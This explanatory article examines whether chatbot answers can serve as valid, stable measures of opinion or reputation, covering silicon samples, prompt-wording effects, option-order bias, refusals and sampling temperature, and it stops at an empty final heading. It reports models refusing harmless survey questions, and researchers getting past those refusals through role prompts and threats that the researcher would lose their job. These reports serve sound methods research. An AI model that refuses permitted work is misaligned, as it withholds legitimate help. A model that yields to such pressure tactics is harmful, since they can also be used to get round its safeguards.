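# Chatbot Answers as a Social Science Measuring Instrument: Validity and Stability

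## What does it mean to measure opinion or reputation by asking a chatbot?

Social scientists usually find out what people think by asking them. Pollsters question a sample of the public, academics convene panels of specialists, and consultancies survey customers about companies and travellers about countries. In the last few years, some researchers, pollsters and firms have begun putting the same questions to chatbots such as ChatGPT. They ask a chatbot the same question many times, or ask it to reply as many different people, and combine the replies into a percentage, an average score or a ranking. They then treat the result, called a chatbot-based index, as a measure of something in the world.

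Asking a chatbot is appealing mostly because it saves money and time. According to its *Q&A* on the future of polling, Pew Research Center, an American survey organisation, picks home addresses at random, writes to them by post, lets people answer by web or phone, and pays them about $11 a survey. A chatbot answers at once and costs almost nothing per question. Whether its answers are useful as data depends a good deal on how it produces them.

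### How a chatbot arrives at an answer

A chatbot runs on a large language model, which is a very large set of numbers (the model's weights) plus code that uses them to predict text. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* illustrates the first stage of training with a sentence about a woman who turned somewhere other than left, in which the model has to predict the last word. Its guesses are close to random at first. After each guess, the training procedure adjusts the weights slightly to make the word that actually came next more probable, and over an enormous quantity of text the guesses become good. That text comes from public web pages, from the company's partners, and from users, trainers and researchers. A model therefore learns about attitudes to immigration, for example, from what people wrote down, and the people who write a lot are not a random sample of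 any population.

OpenAI describes post-training, the next stage, as the step that makes the model safer and more usable. It also determines much of the manner of the replies. According to an O'Reilly guide, a wrong answer about history probably originates in pre-training, whereas a condescending tone or a refusal of a reasonable request is a post-training problem. Refusals make it harder to collect numerical data. In the supporting information for *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, Bisbee, Clinton, Dorff and colleagues (2024) report that when they asked a model in April 2023 for the survey answers of imaginary people, it often refused. Instructing it to reply from the person's perspective, using only the political knowledge that person would have, helped them get around the refusals.

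The prompt is the full text that goes into the model: the question, the answer options and any role description. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word), the software picks one, and the process repeats until the answer is complete. Suppose the prompt asks whether the respondent approves of the president and calls for a one-word answer. The model might, to use invented figures, put a probability of 0.55 on "Disapprove", 0.40 on "Approve" and the rest on other openings, such as the start of a refusal. The software draws at random using those probabilities, so the same question may bring different answers on different occasions, as OpenAI tells its users. One answer from one prompt is a run, and a hundred runs here would give about 55 disapprovals. The sampling temperature, a setting that makes the draw more or less random, can raise or lower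 that count without any change in the model. Many current models also write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and every word of that reasoning also comes from a draw.

The 55 is a probability, not a percentage of people. It describes how likely a word is to come next in text of this kind, after a company has trained the model on documents and then adjusted it to be a helpful assistant. That process doesn't guarantee that 0.55 matches the share of the electorate that disapproves. The two might match, but researchers would have to establish that.

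The first stage of training also stops at some date. Harvard's Ash Center describes a model with training data up to September 2021 that misjudged public opinion because the human respondents had answered after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. The Center proposes letting the model look things up when it answers, and many products now run a web search and add the pages they find to the prompt. Search makes a chatbot more up to date, but it also makes it a different instrument, because its answer depends on what the search returned that day, which may include a poll on the same question.

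### Three ways to turn answers into a number

The design closest to an ordinary poll uses synthetic respondents, meaning a chatbot told to answer a survey as a person with a given description. Ivetta, Moradbakhti and Calvo (2025), in *Synthetic social data*, used a template with slots for age, sex, country, education and social class, followed by a question from the World Values Survey, a long-running international survey of attitudes. A filled-in prompt of this type might read:

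> Answer as a 46-year-old woman in Argentina who finished secondary school and sees herself as working class. How satisfied are you with your household's finances, from 1 (not at all) to 10 (completely)? Reply with a number only.

The researcher repeats the question with a new description of a person each time, until the descriptions cover the population of interest. Ivetta and colleagues did this for four countries and six models, in Spanish for Argentina and Mandarin for China, and compared the average answer to each question with the average from the human survey. The survey firm Verasight wrote descriptions of 1,500 people who had taken one of its real polls and asked a model whether each of them approved of Donald Trump. It shuffled the order of the answer options, as in a real questionnaire, and tallied the 1,500 replies.

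A silicon sample is a set of synthetic respondents used in place of a human sample. In *Here Come the Synthetic Voters* (Karpas, 2026), a podcast about election campaigns, Claudio Novelli of Yale's Digital Ethics Lab describes a range of respondents from least to most detailed. It runs from a general chatbot that simply invents a persona to a digital twin, a copy of one real person built from that person's own information. In between are populations of personas that match the statistical make-up of a real population without copying anyone in it. In each case, the share of synthetic respondents who give an answer is supposed to represent the share of real people who would give it.

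A researcher can also drop the crowd and treat the chatbot as an authority:

> You are a specialist in European party politics. Where does this party stand on economic policy, from 0 (far left) to 10 (far right)? Reply with a number only.

Researchers usually run such a prompt several times and average the scores. The result is meant to estimate either the party's actual position or what a panel of specialists would say about it. Political scientists often treat the two as interchangeable because a panel of specialists is the best evidence they have, but a chatbot could agree with the panel and share its mistakes. In text coding, a related design, the researcher gives the model a speech or a social media post and asks it to label the text, for example as offensive or not. Text coding is easier to defend because the evidence is in the prompt, whereas a model scoring a party has only its weights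 and, if available, a web search to draw on.

Finally there is counting, which is popular for companies and other brands:

> Which five companies would you recommend for home insurance in Canada?

Here the analyst runs the question and some variants a few hundred times, without asking for a rating, then calculates how often each company appears, how high in the list, and how favourable the words around its name are. A second language model often judges favourability, which adds a text-coding step with its own errors. The resulting share or score is supposed to represent the company's reputation, or sometimes only its visibility to people who use chatbots, which is a different thing.

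### Construct, reliability and validity

A construct is the thing a study wants to measure, such as public approval, corporate reputation or expert consensus. None of these can be measured directly, the way an object can be weighed. Recht (2026), in *Frontiers in Making up People*, contrasts the number of ballots cast for a candidate, which is a hard quantity, with the percentage of likely voters who would choose that candidate today, which is an estimate of something much fuzzier. For Recht, a measurement needs a construct that exists and can be quantified, whereas a forecast predicts a quantity that does not exist yet.

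Reliability is how far repeated measurements of the same thing agree with each other. Validity is how far a measurement captures the construct it is said to capture. A bathroom scale that always reads 5 kg too high has excellent reliability, since you can step on it ten times and get the same figure, and poor validity as a measure of your weight. In symbols, one can write a score as

$$x = c + b + e,$$

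where $c$ is the true value of the construct, $b$ is an error that recurs every time and $e$ is an error that changes from one run to the next. Averaging many runs shrinks $e$ and leaves $b$ exactly where it was. With chatbots more runs are cheap, so $e$ is the easy part. Agreement between runs of a single prompt is also the most forgiving test of reliability, because a measure can pass it and still jump when someone rewords the question or the company replaces the model.

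The bathroom scale is a mild case. It still ranks people correctly by weight and shows whether a diet is working, and anyone who knows about the 5 kg error can subtract it. A chatbot measure can have errors that can't be corrected this way, even when its results are stable. In *Reproducibility is not construct validity*, Batzdorfer and Santagiustina (2026) had a language model, Qwen3.5, score submissions to the European Commission's consultation on its planned AI law. The model gave each text separate scores from 0 to 5 for concern about safety, about rights and about whether AI systems can explain their decisions. For 348 of the submissions, the same organisations and individuals had also answered survey questions on those topics. The model's scores agreed almost perfectly across five separate passes, with intraclass correlations of 0.994 to 0.996. (An intraclass correlation of 1 would mean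 that all the variation in the scores lay between documents and none between passes.) But the scores had little relation to the same respondents' survey answers, with correlations of 0.18 for rights, 0.10 for explainability and 0.03 for safety.

Batzdorfer and Santagiustina do not conclude that the scores are worthless. A public submission is advocacy, and the prompt captured how prominently a text voiced concern, while the survey asked how concerned the respondent was. Business associations, for instance, appeared more worried in their submissions than in their survey answers. The model may well have been measuring something consistently. But a researcher who published the scores as the respondents' private concerns would have misidentified what they measured, and running the model more times would not have revealed the error.

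No single test shows that a measure is valid, but several kinds of evidence can support it. For a chatbot-based index of presidential approval, face validity is plausibility, so a rating of 42% would pass and one of 97% would not. This is easy to check but is weak evidence. Convergent validity is agreement with another accepted measure of the same construct, such as the average of good polls taken in the same week. It can be strong evidence, but only as strong as the other measure. Predictive validity is a link to an outside outcome that should go along with the construct, such as how the president's party does at the next election. A measure should also behave as theory expects, which some authors call hypothesis validity. Approval should differ sharply between the parties' supporters, so an index that showed no such difference would be doubtful however well its overall figure matched the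 polls.

The convergent test, which checks whether a measure agrees with other measures of the same thing, calls for extra caution with chatbots. Agreement between two thermometers is informative because their readings are independent. A language model's training data may include last month's approval polls, or the model may find this morning's through a web search. Its agreement with the polls then shows mainly that it can reproduce a published number.

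### How much checking researchers actually do

*Validating LLMs in social science* (Desai, Card and Jacobs, 2026) provides the best evidence on current practice with large language models (LLMs). The review began with 2,143 papers published between 2022 and September 2025 in eight leading journals of political science, sociology, psychology and general social science. A keyword search cut these to 246. Two coders kept every paper that used a prompted LLM to produce a number or category for a social concept, and excluded papers about the abilities of the models themselves. That left 27 papers containing 50 separate measurement tasks, more than half of them from one journal, the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. None came from the three sociology journals.

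Of the 50 tasks, 47 involved coding text, and the other 3, from two papers, involved simulating survey respondents ("silicon samples"). The review is therefore good evidence of how carefully social scientists use language models as instruments, but it provides very little evidence about silicon samples. It does not cover reputation indices or commercial simulated polls unless a journal article used one.

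Desai and colleagues first looked at how each task defined its concept. In 29 tasks, researchers gave only a single word or short phrase. One prompt asked for a 1 or 0 on whether a post was offensive, without saying what counted as offensive. Seven tasks gave the model a dictionary-style definition, and 4 gave it a detailed one with rules for what to include and exclude. Human coders sometimes work from vague instructions too, but they share training and can discuss hard cases. When the model fills in the meaning of "offensive", nobody knows whose meaning it is. Longer prompts don't always help, because other researchers have found that detailed definitions sometimes make a model's coding worse. Desai and colleagues want papers to include a precise definition, whether or not it also goes into the prompt, so that there is something to validate against.

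Reporting was also patchy. Researchers gave the prompt for 45 of the 50 tasks and named a model for 48, although often only as "ChatGPT", a product whose underlying model changes. They reported the sampling settings for 26 tasks, how they handled unusable answers for 21, and how they turned the model's written replies into numbers for only 6. The handling of unusable answers could matter more than it seems to. One team discarded posts that triggered a content filter, while another kept asking until the model gave a number. If the model refuses to answer mostly when posts are about sensitive subjects, discarding those posts removes the subjects from the data unnoticed.

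Convergent evidence was the most common form of validation. In 38 tasks (the count in the review's chart; its text gives 39), researchers compared the model's output with another measure of the same concept. They reported no validation for 8 tasks, spread over six papers, and 5 of those 8 supplied measurements for the paper's main study. Of the 42 tasks with some validation, 28 had only one kind.

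The comparisons varied in quality. For 30 tasks, the model's output was compared with people's labels or survey data. For 16, it was compared with the output of another computer method, sometimes as well as human labels, and researchers who used an off-the-shelf tool for this mostly had not checked that it worked on their material. In at least one case, the human labels covered 50 of 68,000 posts. Many papers reported simple percentage agreement, which makes a model look better than it is when one category is rare. If 5 posts in 100 are offensive, a model that labels every post inoffensive is right 95% of the time. Desai and colleagues also worry about relying on convergent evidence alone, however well done, because agreement with an older measure carries forward whatever was wrong with that measure.

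The review is limited because it covers only 27 papers, one author did most of the interpretive coding, and it counts the checks researchers made without assessing how well the models did on them. Still, the papers appeared in leading refereed journals, and for roughly one task in six, the paper shows no sign that anyone checked the instrument. Commercial indices, which have no referees, probably do no better.

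### What a chatbot says about X, and what people think about X

A few hundred replies to the home insurance question directly measure what that chatbot tells people who ask it about home insurance, which an insurer might reasonably pay to know. An analyst who concludes from these replies that the company has the third-best reputation in Canada needs further argument, because that is a claim about Canadians and the analyst has not surveyed any.

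It is easy to mistake a model's prediction of public opinion for a measurement of it. *Topline Results Maternal Health Poll* (2026), which the American policy organisation Heartland Forward released in March 2026, reported that 88% of Americans regard maternal mortality as a serious problem, that 78.8% support more federal funding to address it, and that nearly 60% of respondents had been through complications in pregnancy or childbirth or were close to someone who had. According to a note at the end, Aaru, the firm that produced the figures, simulates thousands of individuals from demographic and behavioural data. The 88% is therefore a model's prediction of what Americans would say. The 60% is odder because it reads as a report of people's experiences, but the simulated respondents have never been pregnant or known anyone who was. Axios' *Olivia Walton* (2026), a news story tied to the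 release, now ends with an editor's note, added after publication, that Aaru is an AI simulation research firm.

The poll aggregator 50+1 (2026) responded by excluding simulated polls from its averages, including those that mix human and artificial respondents. One of its arguments is that polls exist to let people speak for themselves, and the other is statistical. A random sample of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, and a sample of 50,000 has one of less than half a point, because each additional person adds information about the public. The same formula gives the same small margin for 50,000 synthetic respondents, but they all come from one model, so the margin measures only how precisely the analyst has estimated the model's answer. If the model is 8 points off, the result will be 8 points off too, however many respondents are simulated.

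None of this shows that a simulated number must be wrong, and 50+1 allows that simulations may come close to real opinion on some questions and may get much better soon. Human polls also involve modelling, since pollsters weight their samples to make up for people who did not answer. Recht goes further and sees nothing wrong with modelling when the aim is a forecast, because nobody has to talk to voters to predict an election, and the result shows how good the prediction was. Opinion on maternal health funding has no such result, so the only way to check a prediction of it is to ask people. Pew checked digital twins this way, and Smith (2026) reported in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* that they did a poor job of estimating the public mood.

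Simulated poll results also get used as if they came from real polls. Heartland Forward's press release for the simulated results, *New National Research Finds Americans Ready to Act on Maternal Health*, quotes the organisation's president as saying "it's clear now the public is ready for action". Jennifer Stromer-Galley of Syracuse University, who studies political campaigns, worries in Karpas's podcast that leaders could take their idea of public opinion from an AI system and repeat it to the public. People would then form their opinions partly in response, and later polls of real people would pick that up.

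## How much does the wording of the question change the answer?

There is no standard way to write the prompts behind a figure like Heartland Forward's 88%. The researcher decides how to phrase the question, how to order and label the answers, how to describe the imaginary respondent, whether to require one of the listed answers, how to turn the reply into a number, and what to do when no usable reply comes. Few of these decisions have an obviously right answer, yet they noticeably affect the results.

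### Rewording the question

Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, tested models on the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire of 62 propositions with four answer options, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and no neutral one. They measured the models' own leanings rather than the public's, but they used the same instrument, chatbot answers. They changed only the opening phrase of the prompt, in ten ways, for example from "What is your opinion on" to "What is your view on". GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts" and disagreed when asked for its "view". It switched between agreeing and disagreeing on 23 of the 62 propositions, and the small open model Mistral 7B did so on 14. For each model, the results from the two most distant paraphrases lay further apart on the test's map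 than Joe Biden and Donald Trump did in 2020, but both models stayed in the left-libertarian quarter under every paraphrase.

Even changes that leave a question's meaning the same can change the answer. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) tested models on 6 to 20 paraphrases of each World Values Survey question and found that answers sometimes depended on whether "God" was capitalised or whether "organisation" was spelled with an s or a z. The models also favoured the option "somewhat important" over "moderately important" and tended to avoid "rather important".

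A careful researcher will therefore use several paraphrases, but standard statistical tests can then find differences that don't exist. Helm and Priebe (2026), in *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test*, studied simulations in which a firm shows two messages to many synthetic customers to see which sells better. They split 50 paraphrases of a customer's wish to buy sneakers into two halves and tested whether the synthetic customers preferred one half. Both halves described the same product, so a test at the usual 5% level should have found a difference about 5% of the time. In the worst settings, two standard tests found a difference more than 80% of the time.

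Their explanation starts from a model of how likely synthetic customer $i$ is to say yes to paraphrase $j$:

$$\text{logit}(p_{ij}) = \text{logit}(p_i) + u_j + \varepsilon_{ij}.$$

(The logit converts probabilities to a scale on which effects can be added.) Here $p_i$ is the customer's underlying inclination, $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is a shift specific to that customer and that paraphrase, and $u_j$ is a shift that the paraphrase causes in every customer. Adding customers averages out $\varepsilon_{ij}$ but not $u_j$. The standard tests treat the customers as independent, so a difference that comes from the phrasing looks more and more significant as the sample grows. Helm and Priebe's replacement treats the paraphrase as the unit of evidence. It computes the average difference between the messages for each paraphrase, randomly flips the signs of these differences many times, and checks how often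 the result is a gap as large as the observed one. For the same total number of responses, 20 paraphrases with 5 repeats each detected real differences better than 5 paraphrases with 20 repeats for nearly every model.

### The order and labels of the options

The early evidence on answer options was bad. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, put 25 questions from the American Community Survey, a yearly survey by the US Census Bureau, to 43 models. They described no particular person. They labelled the options A, B, C and so on, and read off the probability that the model gave to each letter as its next token. They then measured a model's preference for the letter A as

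$$\text{A-bias} = P(\text{A}) - \frac{1}{k},$$

where $k$ is the number of options and $P(\text{A})$ is an average over different orderings of the answers. A model that responded only to the content would score zero. All 43 had a substantial bias, and some of the smaller ones gave nearly the same letter every time. With GPT-2, reversing "male" and "female" was enough to turn a population with far too many women into one with far too few.

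Randomising the order of the options, as Verasight did, removes this bias from the average. But when Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues randomised the order, the models spread their answers almost evenly over the options, even on questions such as whether the person had given birth in the past year, where most Americans answer no. Models with post-training still gave more even answers than any human population in the comparison, although post-training did bring the largest models' answers nearer to the census. This undercut earlier claims about whose views the models reflected, because a model that answers at random will look most like whichever group is most evenly split. For the same reason, an index of public opinion built from random answers will look accurate on a question that divides the public evenly.

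Newer models still have these habits. Satla and Nagaraj (2026), in *Labels, Sources and Routes*, asked 59 model versions to choose between options where any choice was acceptable. Choices were uneven in 743 of 1,053 tests. One version of Cohere's Command model chose the meaningless label RV in 47 of 48 usable answers, wherever RV stood in the list, while Grok 3 chose the first option 50 times out of 50. Models did not consistently prefer the first option, however. Of the 477 tests in which the first position mattered, models favored it in 266 and avoided it in 211.

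A habit of favoring options by their position shows most easily when the choice is arbitrary. Satla and Nagaraj gave 60 reasoning questions to 41 model versions and compared how many answers changed when they reordered the options with how many changed when they repeated the prompt unchanged. In one group of 18 versions, reordering changed about 8 more answers per hundred than repetition did, and in another group of 10 it changed about 17 more. In the remaining 13, the difference was half an answer per hundred, which is indistinguishable from zero. That last result is encouraging, but most of these questions have right answers, and a model that can work out a date has a reason to ignore the order of the options that it lacks when answering an opinion question.

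The evidence is thinner for simulated opinions. In a small pilot for *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions* (2026), researchers reversed the option labels for 256 synthetic respondents. Their purpose-built method reduced the resulting shift in the answers only slightly, from 0.123 to 0.112 on a scale where 0 means no change. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026), a simulation covering 28 countries, used one fixed order for the options and one for the facts about each person, and lists this as a limitation.

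### Describing the respondent

*Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?* (Shor, Kennedy and Austin, 2026), a working draft, tested language models against the 2021 Cooperative Election Study, a large American survey. The researchers gave each model the profiles of more than 17,000 real respondents and asked for each person's position on 30 policy questions. The abstract counts 18 models, but the results tables list about 30. The best models, versions of Claude, predicted 72% of individual answers correctly, and the worst model predicted 61%. Claude made 35% fewer errors than always guessing the majority answer would. When the models' answers were used to estimate the overall percentage in favour of a policy, the average error ranged from 8 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 24 for the weakest model. Errors were larger for subgroups. GPT-3.5 Turbo missed by an average of 10 points for the whole sample,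 18 for Democrats and 30 for Republicans.

Shor and colleagues then gave GPT-3.5 Turbo the same facts about 200 respondents, in the same words, in 100 random orders. The lowest and highest estimates of overall support differed by 6 points on border patrols and by 20 on allowing abortion only after rape or incest or to save the mother's life. Support for cutting police spending ranged from 36% to 52%, and support for joining the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement, from 44% to 58%. Depending on the order, a researcher could have reported majority or minority support for either policy.

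The abstract describes this as severe sensitivity to prompt wording, although the wording never changed. The ranges also make the problem look somewhat worse than it is, because each is the gap between the two most extreme results in a hundred. The standard deviations, which measure how far a typical ordering is from the average, are 1.3 to 4 points. Some of that may be ordinary variation between runs, since the test didn't include a comparison with the order fixed. GPT-3.5 Turbo is also an old model. Still, an error of up to 4 points from shuffling a list is larger than the sampling error of many good polls.

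Huang and Lee (2026), in *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*, ran a more controlled test on newer models. They gave GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash six facts about each of 340 respondents to the 2022 General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, and had the models predict each person's answers to two questions about vaccines. They varied where party identification came in the list of facts, and whether the prompt was a casual paragraph or a formal survey record with labelled fields. Weighted kappa measured how well the predictions agreed with each person's actual answers, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would give. The Wasserstein distance measured how far the predicted distribution of answers was from the real one, as the average number of steps along the answer scale that responses would have to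 move to match it.

Kappa went up in 23 of 24 comparisons, seven of them clearly. But on one question, about confidence in the federal government's oversight of vaccine safety, the formal prompt raised Claude's kappa by 0.046 on average and also moved its overall distribution further from the truth, by 0.036 of a step. It seems odd that a prompt could predict people better and the population worse. An invented example with ten people, five of them confident and five not, shows how it works:

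| | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| Confident people predicted correctly | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Unconfident people predicted correctly | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| All people predicted correctly | 6 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Kappa | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Predicted share who are confident (true share 50%) | 50% | 80% |

Prompt A makes four mistakes, two in each direction, so they cancel out in the poll's overall result. Prompt B makes only three, but they all go in the same direction and skew the total. A pollster who only needs the overall result should therefore get a better estimate from Prompt A. Prompt B is better for filling in answers that particular respondents skipped, because it gets more individual answers right.

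Claude's case had a further twist. With quadratic weights, which penalise large misses more heavily, kappa is

$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{\text{MSE}}{s_m^2 + s_h^2 + (\bar{m} - \bar{h})^2},$$

where MSE is the average squared gap between predicted and real answers, $s_m^2$ and $s_h^2$ are the variances of the model's and the humans' answers, and $\bar{m}$ and $\bar{h}$ are their averages. A model can raise its kappa just by spreading its answers more widely, because that makes the denominator larger. When Huang and Lee split up Claude's gain, its squared error had in fact risen slightly, so the whole gain came from the denominator.

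This conflict was the exception in their data. Of 17 clear changes in the overall distribution, 15 were improvements. But Claude's conflict appeared under all three formal wordings they tried, and the same formal prompt improved the distribution for the other two models, so a prompt that one team has validated on one model can't simply move to another. Rewriting the prompt also has limits as a cure. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, had 37 models answer workplace questionnaires as Lithuanian employees, and neither an instruction to avoid typical biases nor examples of real people's answers closed the gap to the human data. (Asking in English instead of Lithuanian moved the average answer to an item by about a quarter of a scale point.)

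### Refusals and forced choices

Models often decline to answer questions about opinions, so most researchers use prompts that try to force a choice. Röttger and colleagues found 12 earlier studies that had given models the Political Compass Test, and 10 of them did this. When they left out the forcing instruction, none of their ten models gave a valid answer every time. The highest rate was 76%, and the four GPT models produced one valid answer between them. In a sample of 100 invalid answers, 95 included a statement that the model could not express an opinion, but 63 gave arguments for both sides and only 6 refused to engage.

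Röttger and colleagues then added pressure to the prompt, up to telling the model that the researcher would lose their job. GPT-3.5 mostly complied, GPT-4 did not, and the Llama 2 models followed a plain instruction but stopped answering when threats were added. A study that forces a choice and drops the failures will therefore have data only from the models that comply. The answers may also change with the format. When they asked for a blog post or an opinion piece that took a clear stance, the majority answer went from agreement to disagreement on 19 of 62 propositions for GPT-3.5 and 23 for Mistral, and never from disagreement to agreement.

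*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends forced choice as the only practical format for collecting millions of answers, and cites evidence that models lean the same way politically on many different tests. That evidence fits the finding that paraphrases left both models in the same quarter of the map. This is a fair defence of using forced choice to find which way a model leans, but it doesn't justify using the format to estimate a percentage.

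Giving the model a persona reduces refusals but does not eliminate them. In *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, Cummins (2025) re-ran a well-known silicon-sample study by Lisa Argyle and colleagues in 66 ways. Each time, a model had to predict one of a person's survey answers from the others. In 13 of the 66, the analysis was impossible because some models refused to guess a person's age, gender or race. In the other 53, the number of people with complete data ranged from 6 to 500.

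Personas also create the opposite problem of too much opinion. In Huang and Lee's study, 26% of real respondents neither agreed nor disagreed that vaccines are safe. GPT-5.4-mini gave that answer for none of its personas, Gemini for 1% and Claude for 5%. Earlier survey research suggests that many people who choose the neutral option have no opinion, so a silicon sample may hide how many people haven't thought about a subject.

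### Turning the reply into a number

Even when the question's wording is fixed, researchers can turn a model's output into a survey answer in several ways. *Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) compared eight methods, using ten open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) to simulate 32 million answers to four political surveys from the United States and Germany. The methods fall into three families. Researchers can read the probabilities of the first token, as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues did. They can use software to restrict the model to the listed options or make it state a percentage for each option. Or they can let the model write freely and use a second prompt to sort the text into a category.

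Reading token probabilities gave the worst results. Restricting the model to valid options instead raised accuracy on individual vote choice by 0.15 for the United States and by 0.22 to 0.24 for Germany, on a scale from 0 to 1 that weights small and large parties equally. On a set of American questions about social change, the gain was close to zero. Asking for percentages produced the closest match to the distribution of answers within groups. Letting the model reason first brought no consistent benefit.

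Ahnert and colleagues also reversed the options and switched between letters and full text. For the largest models, agreement across these versions was 0.74 with restricted choice and 0.27 with first-token probabilities, where 1 is perfect agreement. Some of the letter bias in the early research may therefore have come from the method of reading the answers. Small models gave unstable answers with every method.

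The best result for this kind of engineering comes from market research. In *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings*, Maier, Rismal and colleagues (2025), from Colgate-Palmolive and the consultancy PyMC Labs, used 57 surveys in which 9,300 Americans rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to buy a proposed personal care product. When they asked GPT-4o to play the same people and give a number, it nearly always answered 3, while most of the real respondents answered 4 or 5. The researchers then let the model write a sentence or two instead, and converted the text into ratings with a method they call semantic similarity rating.

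The method uses an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text. Texts with similar meanings have similar lists. Maier and colleagues wrote five reference statements, one for each point on the scale from very unlikely to buy (1) to very likely to buy (5). Software measures the similarity between the reply's embedding and each statement's, subtracts the lowest of the five similarities from all of them, and rescales the results to add up to 1. A reply such as "I'd probably buy it" then becomes a spread of probability, mostly over 4 and 5, instead of a single rating. The team averaged these spreads over six sets of reference statements. The match between the synthetic and real distributions rose from 0.26 to 0.88 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the ranking of products reached 90% of what the paper calls human test–retest reliability.

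Test–retest reliability normally means asking the same people again later, but Maier and colleagues had no second interviews. Instead, they split each survey's participants at random into two halves, 2,000 times, and calculated how well the products' average ratings in one half correlated with those in the other. The 90% is the correlation between synthetic and human averages divided by that figure. It shows that the synthetic panel ranked these products almost as well as a second human panel of half the original size would have done. This is an achievement because the products were hard to tell apart, with average ratings clustered around 4. The figure does not mean that 90% of answers matched, or that the correlation was 0.9. If the two human halves correlated at 0.64, for example, 90% of that would be 0.58. A score of 100% would not be the maximum either, because both human halves contain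 sampling noise. In this example, a panel that matched the true averages exactly would correlate with one half at 0.8, the square root of 0.64, and so would score 125%.

The rating levels were also off, because synthetic customers marked down unattractive products much more than people did. Maier and colleagues acknowledge that they adjusted the reference statements by hand on the same 57 surveys they used for scoring. Their single test on another question, whether the product was relevant, used new reference statements and gives a fairer hint of how well the method generalizes. The method reached 82% on that question, while the simpler approach of asking the model to rate its own text reached 91%. Removing the personal details produced a stronger form of the conflict Huang and Lee found. With Gemini, the distribution matched the human one more closely than ever, at 0.91, but the ranking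 score fell from 92% to 50%.

### Choosing the prompt after seeing the results

Cummins combined four of these decisions (the model, its sampling or reasoning setting, the amount of personal detail, and whether to ask the questions together or separately) and arrived at 252 defensible set-ups for one small study. The study estimated the correlation between two psychological scales, one on whether people get what they deserve and one on gut feelings about Black and white Americans. The correlation was 0.26 among 85 real people, but it ranged from −0.40 to 0.78 across the set-ups. The re-run of the Argyle study scored how well each silicon sample reproduced the pattern of associations among survey answers. The scores ranged from 0.23 to 0.84, with a median of 0.58, compared with 0.72 in the original study. Someone who wanted to show that silicon samples work, or that they don't, could have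 chosen a set-up that gave that result and described it truthfully.

The 85-person study is weaker evidence than it looks because a benchmark that small is not very reliable. When Cummins split the real people into random halves, the correlations in the two halves typically differed by 0.24, about the same as a silicon sample's error. This problem is smaller in the second study, which had 500 people.

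Choosing the set-up that best matches some human data is also unreliable. Cummins picked the best set-up using half of the people in each study and tested it on the other half. In the small study, the winner came within 0.003 of the human correlation on the first half but missed by 0.38 on the second. The larger study's winner did much better, falling only from 0.88 to 0.80. But that set-up, GPT-3.5 with a high temperature and full personal details, had done worse than most on the first study's correlation. Cummins recommends fixing the purpose and the measure of success in advance, publishing the results of every plausible set-up, and testing the chosen one on human data not used to choose it. Cummins notes that these steps remove much of the saving in time and money that made silicon samples attractive.

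Human surveys have wording effects too, and pollsters have studied them for decades, often by giving two versions of a question to random halves of a sample. A loaded question pushes all the human respondents the same way, much as a paraphrase pushes all the synthetic ones. Röttger and colleagues judge the instability of models to be "clearly much more extreme" than that of people, but they ran no human comparison, and the newer results on reasoning questions suggest that some models are now fairly steady.

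Models and people are sensitive to different things. People tend to favour options near the start of a list, whereas Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that models favour the option labelled A even when it appears elsewhere. Cummins cites an experiment by Schröder and colleagues in which small rewordings changed the meaning of moral scenarios. The human participants changed their ratings, but the models' ratings stayed almost the same. A wording effect in people often means that they understood the two questions differently, so it can tell a pollster something about public opinion, whereas a model's preference for the letter A cannot. Shor and colleagues add that the instructions and persona in a synthetic survey can also be badly worded, a source of error with no equivalent in a human questionnaire. Selective reporting is also easier with a chatbot. A pollster would have to pay for 252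 surveys to try 252 versions on the public, but a researcher can run them all on a chatbot in an afternoon and publish only one.

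## What does the sampling temperature do to the result?

Besides wording the prompt, researchers have to choose a sampling temperature, which controls how much chance enters the answer. Desai and colleagues found that papers often leave out their sampling settings, although these settings can change a published percentage a great deal.

### From scores to percentages

A language model gives each possible next token a score, called a logit. The software turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax formula:

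$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}},$$

where $z_i$ is the score of option $i$, $T$ is the temperature, and the sum runs over all the options. Suppose a question offers "agree", "not sure" and "disagree", and the model scores them 2, 1 and 0. At a temperature of 1, the three exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so "agree" gets 7.39/11.11, or about 67%. A lower temperature stretches the gaps between the scores and a higher one shrinks them (the rows below may not add up to 100 because of rounding):

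| Temperature | Agree | Not sure | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 87% | 12% | 2% |
| 1 | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| 2 | 51% | 31% | 19% |

An analyst who reads the "agree" column as the share of the public who agree could report a narrow majority or an overwhelming one, depending on the row, even though the model, the question and the public are the same throughout.

Dividing one probability by another gives the odds between two options:

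$$\frac{p_i}{p_j} = e^{(z_i - z_j)/T}.$$

Halving the temperature therefore squares the odds. This never changes which option is most likely for a given prompt, but it can change which is most popular in a silicon sample, because the sample averages over many prompts. Suppose two invented respondents each have a 55% chance of approving of the president and a third has a 5% chance. At a temperature of 1, expected approval is 38%. Near zero, the first two always approve and the third never does, so approval is 67%.

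### Why the spread of answers is not the spread of opinion

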